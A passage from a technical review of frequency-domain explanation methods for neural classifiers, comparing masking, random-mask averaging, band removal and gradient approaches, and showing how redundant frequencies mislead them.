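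Removing frequencies permanently, one after another, doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order of removal. If the procedure tests the body stripes first, it discards them as dispensable and then keeps the leg stripes as essential. Testing the leg stripes first gives the opposite result. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this kind of dependence.

They also applied each class's map to images of the other classes. This check would work equally well for class-level masks. With the zebra map, the ResNet-18 labelled 12% of the other images "zebra", up from 0.2% without it. The most extreme case was a network trained on images with altered textures. With its "siamese cat" map, it kept that label for 98% of the siamese cat images but also gave it to 55% of all other images. Those frequencies are sufficient for the label but do little to distinguish siamese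 cats from other images.

Averaging over random masks avoids the problem of single removal. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, draw N random on/off masks M₁, …, M_N that keep each frequency with probability 0.5, run the classifier on each masked signal, and compute

R(k) = (1 / 0.5N) Σₙ f_c(x masked by Mₙ) · Mₙ(k)

This estimates the average class probability when frequency k is present. For the zebra, the estimate is 1 for each of the two stripe waves and 0.75 for a frequency that the classifier ignores, because three quarters of random masks keep at least one kind of stripe. Since even ignored frequencies get a positive score, the method never assigns a relevance of zero, and its explanations look complex.

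Brüsch and colleagues tested FreqRISE and two gradient-based methods on artificial signals made by adding waves together. Each signal's class depended only on which of four frequencies it contained. They trained one network on nearly clean signals and another on noisy ones, and both were 100% accurate on clean test signals. For the first network, all three methods ranked the right frequencies highest at least 99% of the time. For the second, FreqRISE still scored 100%, while the gradient-based methods dropped to 52.4% and 63.8%.

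Those signals were an easy case for FreqRISE in one respect, because no frequency could replace another. With ten interchangeable waves instead of two, the gap between a useful wave and an ignored one shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.001, which a few thousand random masks can't detect. Keeping each frequency with probability 0.1 would raise the gap to about 0.35. The published remedy for the method's complexity, setting the lowest 99.7% of the relevances to zero, cut the entropy from 7.09 to 1.17. But it leaves only about four of the 1,281 frequencies, which happens to be the number that mattered in those signals. With photographs, nobody knows that number beforehand, so the cutoff needs care.

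Removing whole frequency bands takes less computation and gives coarser results. Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, studied face recognition, where a network turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They removed the same band from both photographs and recorded how much the similarity changed. In the matching pairs they show, the bands between 1 and 28 cycles had the most influence, and those between 40 and 56 had little.

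This test treats all the frequencies in a band together, so it can detect substitutes close enough to share a band but misses those in different bands, such as stripes of 20 and 35 cycles. Huber and Damer also removed bands in order of influence and found that errors rose faster than when they removed bands of the same width in random order. That supports their ranking, but low bands carry far more energy, and a random order does not control for this difference.

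Gradient methods don't need to remove anything. Kasmi and colleagues' Wavelet Attribution Method computes gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients. They added up the importance of all coefficients at each scale over 1,000 ImageNet explanations and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, combine gradients with correlation in a method called Fast Fourier Correlation. It changes the image by a few steps of gradient descent so that the classifier's loss falls, then scores each frequency by how well the original and the changed image agree there. Write X(k) for the original coefficient, G(k) for the spectrum of the loss gradient, θ for the phase difference between them and η for the step size. After one step,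 their score simplifies to

|X(k)| − 2η · |G(k)| · cos(θ)

A mask's gradient multiplies the strength of the wave by the classifier's sensitivity, whereas this score adds the two. Where the gradient is small, the ranking is nearly the same as ordering by strength alone.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer kept its original decision for 80% of images when given only the top 4% of coefficients, and a ResNet-50 did the same with the top 15%. For three colour channels of 224 × 224 pixels, that is roughly 6,000 and 22,600 coefficients. Both figures are upper limits on what the networks need, because a ranking doesn't show when two high-scoring frequencies duplicate each other.

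### What agreement between methods would show

The table gives the result of each kind of method when either of two waves is sufficient, as for the zebra, and when the classifier needs both.

| Method | Either wave is enough | The classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Keep mask | Marks one | Marks both |
| Deletion mask | Marks both | Marks one |
| Removing one frequency at a time | Marks neither | Marks both |
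| Averaging over random masks | Marks both | Marks both |
| Gradient at the original image | Marks neither | Marks both |
| Gradient averaged along a path from a blank image | Marks both | Marks both |

Disagreement can therefore reveal redundancy. If a keep mask retains a wave that can be removed from the full image without any effect, something else in the image can replace that wave. If random masks also give high relevance to a wave outside the keep mask, that second wave is a good candidate for the replacement. Removing both waves from the full image would show whether it is.

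Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods miss the same things. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn for TDOA Estimation?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that locate a sound from the delay between two microphones. For one of these networks, a transformer, they computed how strongly the estimated delay responds to a small change at each of 129 frequencies, averaged over the test recordings. They then removed each frequency in turn and measured how much the error grew. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94. Signal strength at each frequency had a lower correlation with the growth in error, 0.69.

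This is a good test of whether gradients predict the effect of removing one frequency, and in this network they did. It can't show that the gradients identify every frequency the network could use. In the zebra example, the gradient and the effect of removing one frequency are both zero for each kind of stripe, so the two methods would agree and both miss the stripes. Kang and colleagues would have to remove frequencies in pairs or groups to rule this out.

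The agreement between Kasmi et al. and Karantzas et al. is more convincing. Kasmi et al. used gradients on wavelets, while Karantzas et al. trained Fourier masks, and they studied different networks. Both found that adversarial training moves a network towards coarser content. Methods this different are unlikely to share an error that produces the same shift. Their agreement supports a claim about broad ranges of frequency, but it doesn't show that any single frequency in a mask is the right one.

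Comparisons on the same image classifier are the most useful, because differences between networks can't explain the outcome. Liu and colleagues made one on CIFAR-10 but did not include a learned mask. They scored each ranking by the area between its insertion and deletion curves.

| Ranking of frequencies | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier Correlation | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Strength of the coefficient | 6.34 | 6.26 |
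| Order of frequency | 2.79 | 2.37 |

Ranking frequencies by strength ignores the classifier, yet it did almost as well as the method that uses the classifier's gradients. Liu and colleagues stress that their gradient method did better, but the narrow margin is at least as important when comparing explanations. Two methods can agree on most of their top frequencies merely because both favour strong ones, and a learned mask would also tend to favour them. Overlap between methods should therefore be measured among coefficients of similar strength, where the photograph's spectrum can't produce the agreement.
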